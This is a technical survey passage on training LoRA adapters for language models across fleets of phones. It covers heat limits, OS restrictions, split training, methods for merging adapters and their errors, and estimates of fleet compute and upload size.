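An idle phone cools quickly. After an hour of training, the iPhone recovered half of its lost speed within four minutes and 95% within six, so training in short bursts with rests in between might make sense.

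Geyko and colleagues tested pauses during training on a hot phone. With every schedule they tried, the phone did less work per hour than it did when training continuously. A one-second pause after each step cut the work per hour by 8% to 9%, and a three-second pause cut it by 21% to 22%. Training for ten minutes and then pausing for two cut it by 11% to 12%.

The three-second pause cooled the phone enough to shorten each step from 5.2 seconds to 3.6, but each step and its pause together took 6.6 seconds. Each second of rest saved only about half a second of computing. The iPhone was already using as much power as its case could shed as heat. A processor's power use usually rises faster than its clock speed, so running in fast bursts gets less done per joule than running slowly and steadily.

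iOS also gives apps only a four-level heat warning, not a temperature. After training stopped, the warning took 26 minutes to return to normal, about 20 minutes longer than the speed took to recover. An app that waited for the warning to clear would waste those 20 minutes.

### Why the iPhone's screen has to stay on

Google's keyboard training ran on phones that were idle and charging. An iPhone app cannot train a large model this way because iOS limits what apps can do in the background.

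An app that leaves the screen normally loses access to the graphics processor within seconds. Apple offers one kind of background task that can keep using the processor, but warns that not every device supports this. The iPhone 17 Pro that Geyko and colleagues tested did not, so they had to keep the training app open with the display on for the whole run. Few people would do this for two hours during the day, although some might do it overnight on a charger.

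Apple could let adapter training run while an iPhone charges, as it already does with photo indexing and backups. Training suits this schedule because it has no deadline and can save its progress after every step in a file of a few megabytes. Geyko and colleagues suggest that operating systems allow it when the phone is charging and the screen is off. In their tests, training was 5% to 10% slower when plugged in than on battery, but it would not leave the owner with a drained battery in the morning.

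Android is more permissive than iOS. Its foreground services let an app keep working after the user switches to another app, and it gives apps a forecast of how close the phone is to overheating. So the scheduling problems described here may be specific to iOS, although heat limits any phone.

### Cheaper and older phones

The iPhone 17 Pro was the top of Apple's range in 2025, and a fleet of consumer phones would include many weaker devices. *MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a training framework for Android and tests it on three phones. The iQOO 15 is a recent high-end model with 16 GB of memory, while the Huawei P50 Pro and the cheaper nova 9 Pro have 8 GB each.

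Memory was already a problem with much smaller models. On the two Huawei phones, training an adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, fitted in memory only with checkpointing and a way of computing attention, which relates each token to the others, without storing a large table of scores. Gemma 3-270M has about half as many parameters, but the phone also had to split each batch into smaller pieces and keep the unused parts of the model in storage. Gemma has a much larger vocabulary, and during training the phone computes a score for every word piece in it. Parameter count alone therefore does not determine whether a model will fit.

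The phones were also slow. Geng and colleagues timed updates to a Qwen2.5-0.5B adapter, each using eight examples of up to 128 tokens. An update took 15 seconds on the iQOO and 55 on the nova, or at most 69 and 19 tokens per second. By comparison, a hot iPhone processed 83 to 89 tokens per second with a model six times as large.

Much of that gap comes from software. MobileFineTuner runs only on the phone's general-purpose processor, not its graphics processor, and the tests did not use the usual libraries for fast matrix arithmetic. On the nova, the same update took 34 seconds with another framework, ONNX Runtime, and 142 seconds with PyTorch, the standard research library, running inside a terminal app.

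The largest model in these tests, Gemma 3-1B, ran only on the iQOO. Training an adapter for it took 143 hours on exam questions and 491 hours, almost three weeks, on Wikipedia articles. Geng and colleagues explain that runs of more than 100 hours represent training on data that a person would build up over a long time. In practice, they expect a phone to train each night on that day's records. They tried this for three months with 28 students, whose phones adapted Qwen2.5-0.5B to data from their smartwatches.

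The energy figures for these runs are probably too low. The 143-hour run reportedly used 438 kJ, an average of 0.85 watts, which is about a fifth of what the iPhone drew. Geng and colleagues estimated energy use from the power profile stored in Android instead of measuring it with a meter.

On the nova, the framework slowed training with pauses whenever the battery was below 80%. The processor ran cooler, the phone charged faster, and the training error fell about as quickly as without them. This test tracked battery level and training error, whereas Geyko and colleagues counted completed training steps on the iPhone, so the different results don't necessarily conflict. For an owner who wants a full battery by morning, a slower schedule may be better even if it completes fewer steps.

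*EdgeFlowerTune* puts the same framework into a federated system. Its test fleet adds the Huawei Mate 20, a 2018 phone with 6 GB of memory, and the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer board. It leaves out iPhones because iOS tends to terminate long background jobs that use a lot of memory. Every device could train adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma 3-270M. Gemma 3-1B needed about 10 GB of memory, so only the iQOO could train it, and the mixed fleet could not run federated averaging with that model.

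Gemma 3-1B needs 10 GB, while the iPhone trained a model three times as large in 4.1 GB, partly because MobileFineTuner stores the frozen weights at 32 bits each and the iPhone used 4. Gemma's weights take up about 4 GB at 32 bits, and 4-bit storage would save around 3.5 GB. Training on batches of eight examples, compared with one on the iPhone, also uses more memory. The failures in *EdgeFlowerTune* therefore reflect the software as much as the phones. Better software may already be on its way, since ExecuTorch's new backward kernel works through Vulkan, a graphics interface that Android phones support.

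### Giving the phone less to do

Researchers have also tried to shrink the phone's share of the training by splitting the model between the phone and a server, a method called split training. The phone runs the first layer or layers and sends the output, called activations, to the server. The server runs the rest of the model, computes the gradient and sends part of it back so that the phone can update its own layers.

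Split training greatly reduces the load on the phone. In *EdgeFlowerTune*, each device kept only the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the fleet reached 75% accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions in 28 minutes, compared with 12.5 hours for ordinary federated averaging with LoRA. Split training used 21 kJ of energy instead of 564 kJ, and peak memory on each device was 1.2 GB instead of 3.5 GB. Both methods sent about the same amount of data. Split training was also the only method that could handle Gemma 3-1B on every device.

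The work has moved to a server with two Nvidia A800 data-center chips, which now runs almost the entire model.

Split training also needs a steady connection, because the phone and the server exchange data at every step. The server needs the correct next word to compute the error, and that word may be private. Some systems keep it on the phone by sending the server's output back and computing the error there, but each step then takes four transfers instead of two.

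*Just Talk Once* (Geng, Chen and Luo, 2026) proposes sending the server the list of numbers the model uses to represent the correct word, so that the server can compute the error itself. In one version, the phone uploads everything once and goes offline, and the server finishes the training from its stored copy.

Their own test suggests this hides the word poorly. When they looked up each list of numbers in the model's vocabulary table, they recovered the right word piece 99.7% of the time for GPT-2 and 94.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their design assumes the server does not have that table, but anyone can download it for an open model.

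Side-tuning takes even more work away from the phone. *Fed MobiLLM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the phone only runs the frozen model forward on its own data and uploads activations from several layers. As in split training, the server does the learning. It uses the activations to train a small separate network, which the phones download when it is finished. With RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, this reduced memory use on the device from 1.18 GB to 0.38 GB. Yang and colleagues used Nvidia's Jetson boards in place of phones.

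Training in stages keeps the work on the phone. *Beyond End-to-End* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to address the memory taken up by the model's own weights. It reports that ordinary adapter training on Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, needs 27.1 GB, and the weights account for 91% of that, so LoRA alone cannot solve the problem.

The method trains the adapters in a small window of neighboring layers, then shifts the window by one layer. The layers before the window only run forward, so the phone can release their memory quickly. The layers after it stay out of memory, and their small adapters stand in for them when the phone estimates the model's final output. The server averages the phones' updates but does none of the training.

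With six layers in the window, the method cut peak memory on Llama 2 7B by a factor of 4.3, to about 6.3 GB. The reduction factor ranged from 3.2 to 4.6 across the window sizes that Wu and colleagues tried on this model and on Llama 3.1 8B. 6.3 GB is still slightly more than iOS allows an app on the iPhone 17 Pro, but storing the weights at 4 bits should bring peak memory well below that limit.

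## How are adapters from different phones combined into one?

The coordinator usually averages the phones' B matrices and A matrices separately, then sends both averages back. This only approximates the correct result, because an adapter changes the model through the product BA, and the product of the averages generally differs from the average of the products. Exact methods exist, but they either restrict what the adapter can learn or become too large for thousands of phones.

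### Why averaging the matrices goes wrong

In the smallest possible adapter, B and A are single numbers. Suppose device 1 finishes training with B = A = 1 and device 2 with B = A = −1. Both adapters raise the model's weight by 1, since 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) both equal 1. But B and A each average to 0 across the two devices, so the merged adapter leaves the weight unchanged. Another round of training would not fix this, because the gradient for B is proportional to A and the gradient for A is proportional to B. With both at 0, both gradients are 0 and neither value changes.

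Many pairs of matrices produce the same change. For any invertible r by r matrix R, the pair BR and R⁻¹A has the same product as B and A. In the example, R is −1. Two phones can therefore produce exactly the same change and still hold matrices that cancel each other out.

To find the error in general, let pₖ be phone k's share of the average, so that the shares add up to 1, and let B̄ and Ā be the weighted averages. Phone k's matrices differ from them by bₖ = Bₖ − B̄ and aₖ = Aₖ − Ā. Substituting these into the correct average gives:

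Σ pₖBₖAₖ = B̄Ā + B̄(Σ pₖaₖ) + (Σ pₖbₖ)Ā + Σ pₖbₖaₖ

Differences from an average themselves average to zero, so the two middle terms vanish. The error is what remains:

E = Σ pₖBₖAₖ − B̄Ā = Σ pₖ(Bₖ − B̄)(Aₖ − Ā)

This is the covariance of the two matrices across phones, a measure of how they vary together. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (Zhang, Hu and Xu, 2026) gives an expression of the same form. For the two devices above, it equals ½(1 × 1) + ½(−1 × −1) = 1, which is the entire change that each device's adapter made.

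Real phones rarely end up on opposite sides like this, because every phone in a round starts from the same adapter. Suppose they all start at B = 0 and A = 1. One phone trains to B = 0.10 and A = 1.02, and another to B = 0.30 and A = 1.04. The correct average change is 0.207, and the merged adapter gives 0.206, an error of about half a percent. If both phones had moved half as far, the change would be about half as large but the error only a quarter as large, because the error is proportional to the difference between the phones' B values times the difference between their A values.

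In *FedEx-LoRA*, Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024) compared the merged adapter with the exact average while training RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter language model. The merged adapter's error was larger when devices trained for longer between reports, and it shrank from round to round. Zhang and colleagues found that corresponding parts of different devices' adapters became more alike as training went on.

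Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *FLoRA*, argue that the error from averaging A and B separately comes to outweigh the useful change as more devices join. With two equally weighted phones, separate averaging gives ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁), and half of these terms pair one phone's B with the other's A. With 6,500 phones, nearly all the terms do. But if the phones' matrices are similar, the mixed products are close to the correct ones, so counting them overstates the damage. The error is the covariance between B and A across phones, which hardly depends on the number of phones. Adding phones therefore does not average the error away, although it would average away random noise.

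### Averaging anyway, or freezing one matrix

*Towards Building the Federated GPT* (2023) simply accepts the error. Its method, FedIT, applies federated averaging to B and A separately:

B̄ = Σ pₖBₖ and Ā = Σ pₖAₖ

FedIT requires little computation to merge adapters because the server only adds numbers, and the merged adapter is the same size as each phone's own. Later papers use it as the baseline. In tests by Singhal and colleagues, a three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83.6% on commonsense questions after FedIT, compared with 86.4% after ordinary LoRA training on all the data in one place.

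Freezing A removes the error. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, give every device the same random matrix A₀ and train only B. Then:

Σ pₖBₖA₀ = (Σ pₖBₖ)A₀

FFA-LoRA gives all devices the same A, so the covariance is zero. It also halves the number of values a device trains and uploads.

Sun and colleagues designed it mainly for training with differential privacy. If a device adds noise ξ to both matrices, the adapter becomes:

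(B + ξ_B)(A + ξ_A) = BA + ξ_B A + Bξ_A + ξ_B ξ_A

The last term multiplies noise by noise. With A frozen, the only noise term left is ξ_B A₀. In one test, three simulated devices trained RoBERTa-large to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With a privacy budget ε of 6, ordinary LoRA averaged 39% accuracy, little better than guessing among three answers, while FFA-LoRA reached 79%. But on the three other tasks at the same budget, FFA-LoRA led by at most 2.3 percentage points.

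*Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) reports the opposite result, with ordinary LoRA more accurate than FFA-LoRA in private training. The results may differ because of where the noise is added. Sun and colleagues add it on each device, so even the server never receives an update without noise. This generally requires far more noise than adding it once to the sum of the updates, as Google does for its keyboard. FFA-LoRA may therefore have an advantage only when training is very noisy.

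Freezing A also limits what the adapter can learn. Suppose a layer has two inputs and A₀ is (1, 0). Whatever values B takes, BA₀ can change only how the layer responds to the first input. In a real layer with 2,048 inputs, a rank-8 adapter can respond to only eight fixed combinations of them, chosen at random before training. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) proves that if the best change lies outside this range, some gap remains however long training lasts. Without privacy noise, freezing A can lower scores substantially. In the commonsense test, FFA-LoRA scored 77.4%, six points below FedIT.

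Phones could instead train B in one round and A in the next. Each merge would then be exact, because the matrix that stays fixed is identical on every phone, and both matrices could be trained over time. Sun and colleagues say this converges slowly. In the 2026 paper, each device switches between B and A during its local training. But both matrices then change before the device uploads them, so the covariance error returns if the server averages them separately.

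### Stacking adapters or adding back the error

The FLoRA method of Wang and colleagues keeps every device's adapter intact. The server places the B matrices side by side and the A matrices on top of one another, after multiplying each A by its device's share:

[B₁ B₂ … B_K] × [p₁A₁; p₂A₂; …; p_K A_K] = Σ pₖBₖAₖ

For the two devices at the start, this gives 1 × ½ + (−1) × (−½) = 1, the correct answer. The method works for any mixture of ranks, but the merged adapter's rank is the sum of the individual ranks. The main experiments used ten devices with rank-16 adapters, so the merged adapter had rank 160.

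Stacking rank-8 adapters from 6,500 phones, the cohort size Google used for its keyboard, would produce a stack of rank 52,000. A 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix cannot have a rank above 2,048. The stack would hold 213 million numbers, about 51 times as many as the full matrix. With more than 128 phones, multiplying the stack out and sending the change as a full matrix would take less data, but the download would no longer be small.

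In FLoRA, each device adds the merged change to its base model and starts the next round with a new random adapter. If a phone stores each base weight in 4 bits, rounding could erase a small change unless the phone stored that change separately at higher precision.

Wang and colleagues trained for one to three rounds and found that FLoRA beat FedIT throughout. A seven-billion-parameter Llama model scored 4.21 on a test of chat quality after FLoRA and 3.07 after FedIT. A smaller model answered 31% of multiple-choice questions correctly after FLoRA and 16% after FedIT. This result is harder to interpret because guessing among four options should give about 25%. The model trained with FedIT may have failed to answer in the expected form.

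More recent tests are less favorable. In a 2026 test by Zhang and colleagues, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with FLoRA scored no better than the untuned model, which they attribute to the fresh adapters. Singhal and colleagues had already found that restarting the adapter every round cut a small model's average score on six language tasks from 84 to 53. However, the FLoRA score in Zhang and colleagues' test was identical to the untuned model's in all three repeats, which looks more like failed training than a fair measure of the method.

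FedEx-LoRA, the method of Singhal and colleagues, avoids the restart. The server averages the matrices as FedIT does, then adds the missing covariance to the frozen base model:

W₀ ← W₀ + Σ pₖBₖAₖ − B̄Ā

The devices continue training from B̄ and Ā, and the full model exactly equals the average of the devices' models. With three simulated devices on one graphics processor, FedEx-LoRA scored 86.0% on the commonsense questions, close to the 86.4% from training in one place. That test had only one round. When the same researchers trained a smaller model for 50 rounds, FedEx-LoRA led FedIT by only one point, as expected if the error shrinks over time.

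The correction also grows with the number of devices. Its rank can reach the number of devices times the rank of each adapter, so with thousands of phones it is a full matrix too. Singhal and colleagues call this "prohibitive" and suggest sending only the correction's strongest components, found with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to approximate a matrix by one of lower rank. This keeps the download small but makes the average inexact.

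### Phones of unequal power

FedIT requires every phone to use the same rank. Cho, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous LoRA for Federated Fine-tuning of On-Device Foundation Models*, let weaker devices use a smaller one. In their method, HetLoRA, the server keeps a large adapter and sends each device only the first rₖ columns of B and rows of A. Devices can reduce their rank further if the last columns and rows contribute little. The server fills the missing parts of each returned adapter with zeros and averages, giving each device a share proportional to the overall size of its change:

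pₖ = ‖BₖAₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖BⱼAⱼ‖

Cho and colleagues, some of them at Google Research, tested this on two small versions of Google's PaLM 2 model, using chat data from 100 people, five of whom took part in each round. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the actual text better. On the smaller model, HetLoRA reached 54, compared with 81 when every device had rank 5 and 308 when every device had rank 50. Large adapters learned quickly but soon overfitted, meaning they memorized the training data and did worse on new text.

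The same experiments also tested a method that averaged the products exactly and then used SVD to reduce the result to each device's rank. Its perplexity was 324, so exact averaging evidently helps little if the SVD step then discards much of the result.

*Federated Sketching LoRA* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives each device a random slice of the shared adapter, so that weak devices don't always train the same part. During training, the device uses BSA in place of BA. S is a diagonal matrix with kᵢ nonzero entries, each equal to r/kᵢ, so the device trains only kᵢ of the r columns of B and the matching rows of A. If the shared adapter has rank 64 and a phone trains eight columns and their matching rows, S multiplies their contribution by eight. This scaling makes BSA equal BA when averaged over all possible slices. The server averages the changes to B and A separately, so the covariance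 error remains.

In Fed-PLoRA, the 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues, the device also keeps the parts it does not train. The method treats a rank-R adapter as a sum of R adapters of rank 1. A device picks some of these at random and adds the rest to its frozen weights for the duration of the round:

Wᵢ = W₀ + Σ BⱼAⱼ, summed over the parts j that device i does not train

Every device starts from the complete shared model, so it has to download the whole adapter, but it uploads only the parts it trained. The server then averages each rank-1 part over the devices that trained it.

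Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on a large collection of written tasks, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In the mixed-rank runs, a third of the devices had rank 1, a third had rank 16, and the rest had a rank in between. The scores measure overlap with reference answers:

| Method | Similar data on every device | Each device has 20 of 613 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 33.8 | 33.8 |
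| FedIT, all devices at rank 16 | 66.9 | 61.3 |
| FedIT, all devices at rank 8 | 64.5 | 60.6 |
| Fed-PLoRA, mixed ranks | 65.0 | 60.8 |
| FlexLoRA, mixed ranks | 59.1 | 53.5 |
| HetLoRA, mixed ranks | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| FLoRA, mixed ranks | 33.8 | 33.8 |

FlexLoRA (2024) multiplies each adapter's two matrices together, averages the products, and then reduces the rank with SVD. In its inventors' own comparison, Fed-PLoRA did best among the mixed-rank methods. Plain FedIT did even better when every device could train at rank 16, despite its inexact average. On a set of financial tests with an eight-billion-parameter model, Fed-PLoRA scored about one point higher than FedIT.

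Rank is probably not the main limit on what a phone can do, although these experiments are designed as if it were. A larger rank barely slowed training on the iPhone, and a phone that cannot fit the base model into memory cannot join even at rank 1. Smaller ranks mostly reduce the amount of data uploaded, so methods for combining adapters of unequal rank would probably bring few additional phones into a fleet.

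### When users' data differ

Adapters also diverge because phone owners write about different things. Each phone fits its adapter to its own data, and the longer it trains before sending the adapter back, the further that adapter drifts from the others. This increases the covariance error. Even an exact average may then be a compromise that suits no owner particularly well.

Sun and colleagues measured the effect by dividing the sentence-pair data unevenly among three devices. With the same mixture on every device, LoRA and FFA-LoRA both reached about 87%. When 90% of each device's examples came from a single category, LoRA fell to 82% and FFA-LoRA to 85%. LoRA's results also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points compared with 1.1 for FFA-LoRA.

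When devices have entirely different tasks, combining their adapters can give worse results than training each device alone. *FedALT* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave each of eight simulated devices a different language task. With Llama 2 7B, FedIT scored lower than purely local training on four of the eight tasks. For example, it hurt text classification, though it helped with working out what a pronoun refers to.

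FedALT gives each device two adapters. The device trains an individual adapter on its own data and never replaces it with an average. The other adapter contains the average of everyone else's individual adapters and stays frozen during local training. A small trained component called the mixer decides how much each one contributes to a given input x:

y = W₀x + α(x)B_L A_L x + (1 − α(x))B_R A_R x

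L is the individual adapter, R is the average of the others, and α(x) is between 0 and 1. The mixer stays on the device, but the individual adapter, unlike a per-user adapter that never leaves the phone, goes to the server after every round. On Llama 2 7B, FedALT averaged 67.6 across the eight tasks, compared with 62.9 for local training and 62.2 for FedIT. Local training did better than FedALT at turning structured data into text.

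Keeping a separate adapter for every other participant would allow finer choices, but Bian and colleagues reject this because storage and communication would grow with the number of devices. In their tests, leaving a device's own contribution out of the shared average improved results, but that contribution was an eighth of the total. With 6,500 phones it would be 1/6,500, so leaving it out would make almost no difference.

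FedALT may also have a larger covariance error in a large fleet. The server averages the A and B matrices separately, but the individual adapters never return to a common starting point, so the matrices on different devices can keep drifting apart for as long as training lasts. The largest test had 24 devices.

### From simulated devices to a real fleet

Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, rules out some of these methods. FedIT and FFA-LoRA need only sums. FLoRA and FedEx-LoRA need each device's B and A, because the server cannot compute the sum of the products BₖAₖ from the separate sums of B and A. Each phone could upload its product BₖAₖ instead, which would give the server the exact sum. But for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix at rank 8, that upload would be 128 times larger than B and A together.

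| Method | What the server needs | Simulated devices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| FedIT | Sums of B and A | 3 to 200 in later comparisons |
| FFA-LoRA | Sum of B | 3 |
| FLoRA | Every adapter | 10 |
| FedEx-LoRA | Every adapter | 3 |
| HetLoRA | Sums, if devices compute their own weights | 100 and 298, with 5 and 10 per round |
| Fed-PLoRA | Sums and a count for each rank-1 part | 50 to 200, a tenth of them per round |
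| FedALT | Sums of B and A | 8 to 24 |

HetLoRA's server normally uses each phone's adapter to compute the weight it gives that adapter. But a phone could multiply its matrices by its own ‖BₖAₖ‖ and send that number with them, so the server would need only the sums. Federated Sketching LoRA also needs only sums. In both methods, and in Fed-PLoRA, basic secure aggregation would remove much of the saving in upload. It masks every entry, including the zeros, so a phone that trained a small part would still have to upload a full-size adapter.

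A protected server like Google's could read the individual adapters without revealing them to the company, so it could average them exactly. Phones would still have to download a full matrix or accept an approximation.

The methods in the table were tested on at most 24 adapters per merge, compared with 6,500 updates in one training round for Google's keyboard. Researchers simulated all the devices in these tests by dividing a dataset into parts and training on each part, in turn or in parallel, on ordinary research hardware. The *EdgeFlowerTune* benchmark used real phones, but it covered only a few device models.

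Real phones also take part far less often than the devices in experiments. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, the same three devices trained in all 1,000 rounds, while the phones that trained Google's Japanese keyboard model averaged only two or three rounds out of 3,000. Methods that store something on the device between rounds, as FedALT does with an individual adapter and HetLoRA with a reduced rank, would have little chance to benefit from it unless the phone also trained on its own.

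Simulations usually pick devices at random, while a real coordinator gets whichever phones are charging and online. Cho and colleagues acknowledge another simplifying assumption, that a device's computing power is unrelated to its owner's data. But richer people may own better phones and also write about different things. If better phones train larger adapters, their owners could have more influence on parts of the shared model.

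For a large fleet, plain averaging in the style of FedIT is probably the most practical choice. It needs only sums of the phones' adapters, keeps the download small, and works best when each phone trains briefly and there are many rounds. Google already trained its keyboard models this way. It is still unknown how large the covariance error would be with thousands of real phones.

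## How much training could a million phones do together?

A million iPhones training overnight could do about as much arithmetic as 2,550 H100s, Nvidia's data-center chips, running for the same eight hours. A real federated run would use only a small part of that capacity, because only a few thousand phones can usefully contribute to each round. A cohort of 6,500 phones, the size Google used for its keyboard, would do the work of about 17 H100s, which is enough to fine-tune a small language model.

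### One night with a million iPhones

Geyko and colleagues found that a plugged-in iPhone 17 Pro sustained 83 to 89 tokens per second while training an adapter for a three-billion-parameter model. At 85 tokens per second, one phone would process 2.4 million tokens in eight hours, and a million phones would process 2.4 trillion.

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, because the device multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum. Passing the gradient back through the model costs another 2. Full training needs 2 more to compute a gradient for each weight, but LoRA skips that step for the frozen weights. The night's total for adapter training is therefore:

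4 FLOP × 3 billion parameters × 2.4 trillion tokens ≈ 3 × 10²² FLOP

The iPhone does about 50% more arithmetic than the estimate includes, because gradient checkpointing makes it repeat the forward pass. The estimate leaves out this repetition because a data-center chip has enough memory to avoid most of it.

If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly 40% of its peak rate for 16-bit numbers, it would need about 20,000 hours for the same work. Each iPhone runs at about 10¹² FLOP per second, so about 400 phones match one H100.

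The million phones would use about 30 megawatt-hours. At 0.04 joules per token the total is 27 megawatt-hours, and at about 4 watts per phone for eight hours it is 32. This excludes losses in the charger and the power an idle phone draws anyway. The H100s would use about 14 megawatt-hours if each drew its rated maximum of 700 watts, plus more for cooling and the rest of the servers. Each phone's owner would pay about half a cent for 0.03 kilowatt-hours, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

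### Slower phones and too little text

Most phones are slower than the iPhone 17 Pro, which was among the first phones whose graphics processor has matrix units, circuits built for the multiplications in neural networks. In 2018, Apple stopped reporting how many iPhones it sells, so it is hard to say how many people own a 17 Pro.

In tests by Geng and colleagues, the high-end iQOO 15 performed about a seventh as many FLOP per second as the iPhone, and the cheaper nova 9 Pro about one twenty-seventh as many, though the tests did not use the phones' graphics processors. A million nova 9 Pros would match only about 95 H100s, while training a model a sixth the size.

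Many phones would also be unavailable. Fewer than a quarter of the available phones contributed to Google's Japanese keyboard run. If 250,000 iPhones trained all night, they would match about 640 H100s.

The phones would probably run out of text long before morning. The longest history that Geyko and colleagues trained on came to 2.35 million tokens, counting three passes over it. That is about one night's work for a phone, and it came from an unusually heavy user. In their movie-tagging test, the median user's adapter took three minutes to train. If every phone held that little data, a million iPhones would finish after about 130 H100-hours of work and have nothing more to train on until their owners wrote more.

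A coordinator could get around this by sending text along with the model. At about four bytes per token, a night's supply is only 10 MB. But the phones would then be training on someone else's data, as volunteers' computers do in the internet training projects described below, and the main reason for federated learning would be gone.

### Three thousand rounds with 6,500 phones

Google's Japanese keyboard run gives a more realistic size. It had 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each and took 38 days, or about 18 minutes per round. Suppose the same number of iPhones trained the three-billion-parameter model, for ten minutes per round:

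| | A million phones for one night | 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-hours | 8 million | 3.25 million |
| Tokens processed | 2.4 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Compute | 2.9 × 10²² FLOP | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Time on one H100 | 20,400 hours | 8,300 hours |
| Energy | 27 MWh | 11 MWh |
| Duration | 8 hours | 21 days |
| H100s that would finish in the same time | 2,550 | 17 |

The run in the right-hand column does 40% as much work as the million phones, but it takes 21 days. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each could do nearly as much in the same time. The run takes 21 days only if each round starts as soon as the last one ends. At Google's pace of 18 minutes per round, the fleet would match only nine H100s.

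The estimates still have errors in both directions. A phone that starts cold would process roughly 50% more tokens in ten minutes than the table assumes, but a coordinator that selects 130 phones for every 100 updates it needs would waste some of the energy.

Even so, a trillion tokens is far more than fine-tuning usually takes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes using 14.8 billion tokens of example conversations and other text to turn a newly trained language model into a chatbot. A cohort of 6,500 iPhones training a three-billion-parameter model could process that many tokens in 45 rounds, or seven and a half hours. So a phone fleet has enough computing power to fine-tune a small model, provided it has suitable data and the averaged updates work about as well as ordinary training.

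### Why a larger cohort helps less and less

Putting all million phones into one round would not make training finish 150 times sooner. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (Charles, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) varied the number of simulated devices per round on four tasks: recognizing images, recognizing handwriting, predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, and predicting the next word in posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow. Going from one device to ten could speed up learning a great deal, but the benefit typically leveled off between 10 and 50 devices.

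Fleet size made little difference to that limit. Fifty devices were a tenth of the fleet in the image task but only 0.015% of the 342,477 devices in the Stack Overflow task.

Part of the explanation is that updates from different devices were nearly orthogonal, meaning that they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Averaging such updates cancels most of each one. Let L be the length of each update and c the average cosine similarity between two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated. The average of M updates then has a typical squared length of:

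L² × [c + (1 − c) / M]

The term c comes from what the devices have in common and stays the same however many take part, while the other term comes from their differences and shrinks as the cohort grows. As long as c is small compared with 1/M, a cohort four times as large produces an average half as long, which is the pattern Charles and colleagues measured. If c were 0.01, the two terms would be equal at about 100 devices. With 1,000 devices, the differences would account for only 9% of the squared length, so adding more devices could hardly improve the average.

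The server could take larger steps to make up for the shorter updates. When Charles and colleagues increased the step size in proportion to the cohort size, training broke down with more than 100 devices. Increasing it with the square root of the cohort size was safer, but it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Scaling the average update to a fixed length each round worked better, improving training accuracy for most tasks and cohort sizes.

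Large cohorts also made sudden failures more likely, because they more often included a device whose data clashed badly with the current model. In the handwriting task, accuracy collapsed within a single round in none of the runs with 10 devices, but in 80% of the runs with 800. Clipping the updates prevented these collapses.

These were small models, but large language models behave similarly in data centers, where the number of examples per training step, called the batch size, plays the role of the cohort. A common formula relates the number of steps K needed to reach a given quality to the batch size B:

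K = K_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

K_min is the number of steps needed with an extremely large batch, and B_crit is the critical batch size. At B_crit, training takes 2 × K_min steps. A batch ten times larger cuts this to 1.1 × K_min, but uses 5.5 times as much data. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the theory behind this formula as a useful guide to when returns start to diminish, but not an exact way to find B_crit.

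*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports direct measurements of the critical batch size in language models with one billion and seven billion parameters. It was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then leveled off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them during training, the researchers brought the smaller model to a slightly lower error than the original run in 43% fewer steps. Charles and colleagues had similarly found that starting with cohorts of 50 devices and doubling the number every 300 rounds, up to 800, came close to the accuracy of large cohorts while using data almost as efficiently as small ones.

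The limit also appears in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), runs with batch settings from 64 to 1,024 learned about equally well from the same number of answers, but this did not hold at 2,048 and 4,096.

In each of the ten-minute rounds above, 6,500 phones process 330 million tokens, so a million phones would process 51 billion. That is about 800 times the batch size for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, which Epoch AI puts at 63 million tokens. The comparison is loose, because each phone takes many small steps during a round, but it suggests that most of the phones would add very little.

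Time is the other constraint. An eight-hour night fits 48 ten-minute rounds, however many phones take part, and Google's keyboard models needed thousands of rounds. A coordinator with a million phones would do better to split them into about 150 cohorts, each training a different adapter at the same time.

Privacy is one good reason to use a larger cohort than learning alone would justify. Daly and colleagues calculated that, for the same privacy budget and total number of contributions, larger cohorts improve the ratio of cohort size to noise. They also warn that this ratio drops suddenly whenever extra work forces some phone to contribute one more time, so engineers should stop adding work just before such a drop.

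### How much the phones would have to send

The adapter's size follows from the published dimensions of SmolLM3-3B, the model Geyko and colleagues used. It has 36 blocks, and in each block the adapter changes a query matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 and a value matrix of 2,048 by 512. At rank 8, the number of trained values is:

36 × [8 × (2,048 + 2,048) + 8 × (2,048 + 512)] ≈ 1.9 million

Stored at 16 bits each, they take up 3.8 MB. The full model takes up 6 GB, about 1,600 times as much. Epoch AI gives 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed for consumers, but many connections are far slower:

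| Upload speed | Adapter | Full model |
|---|---|---|
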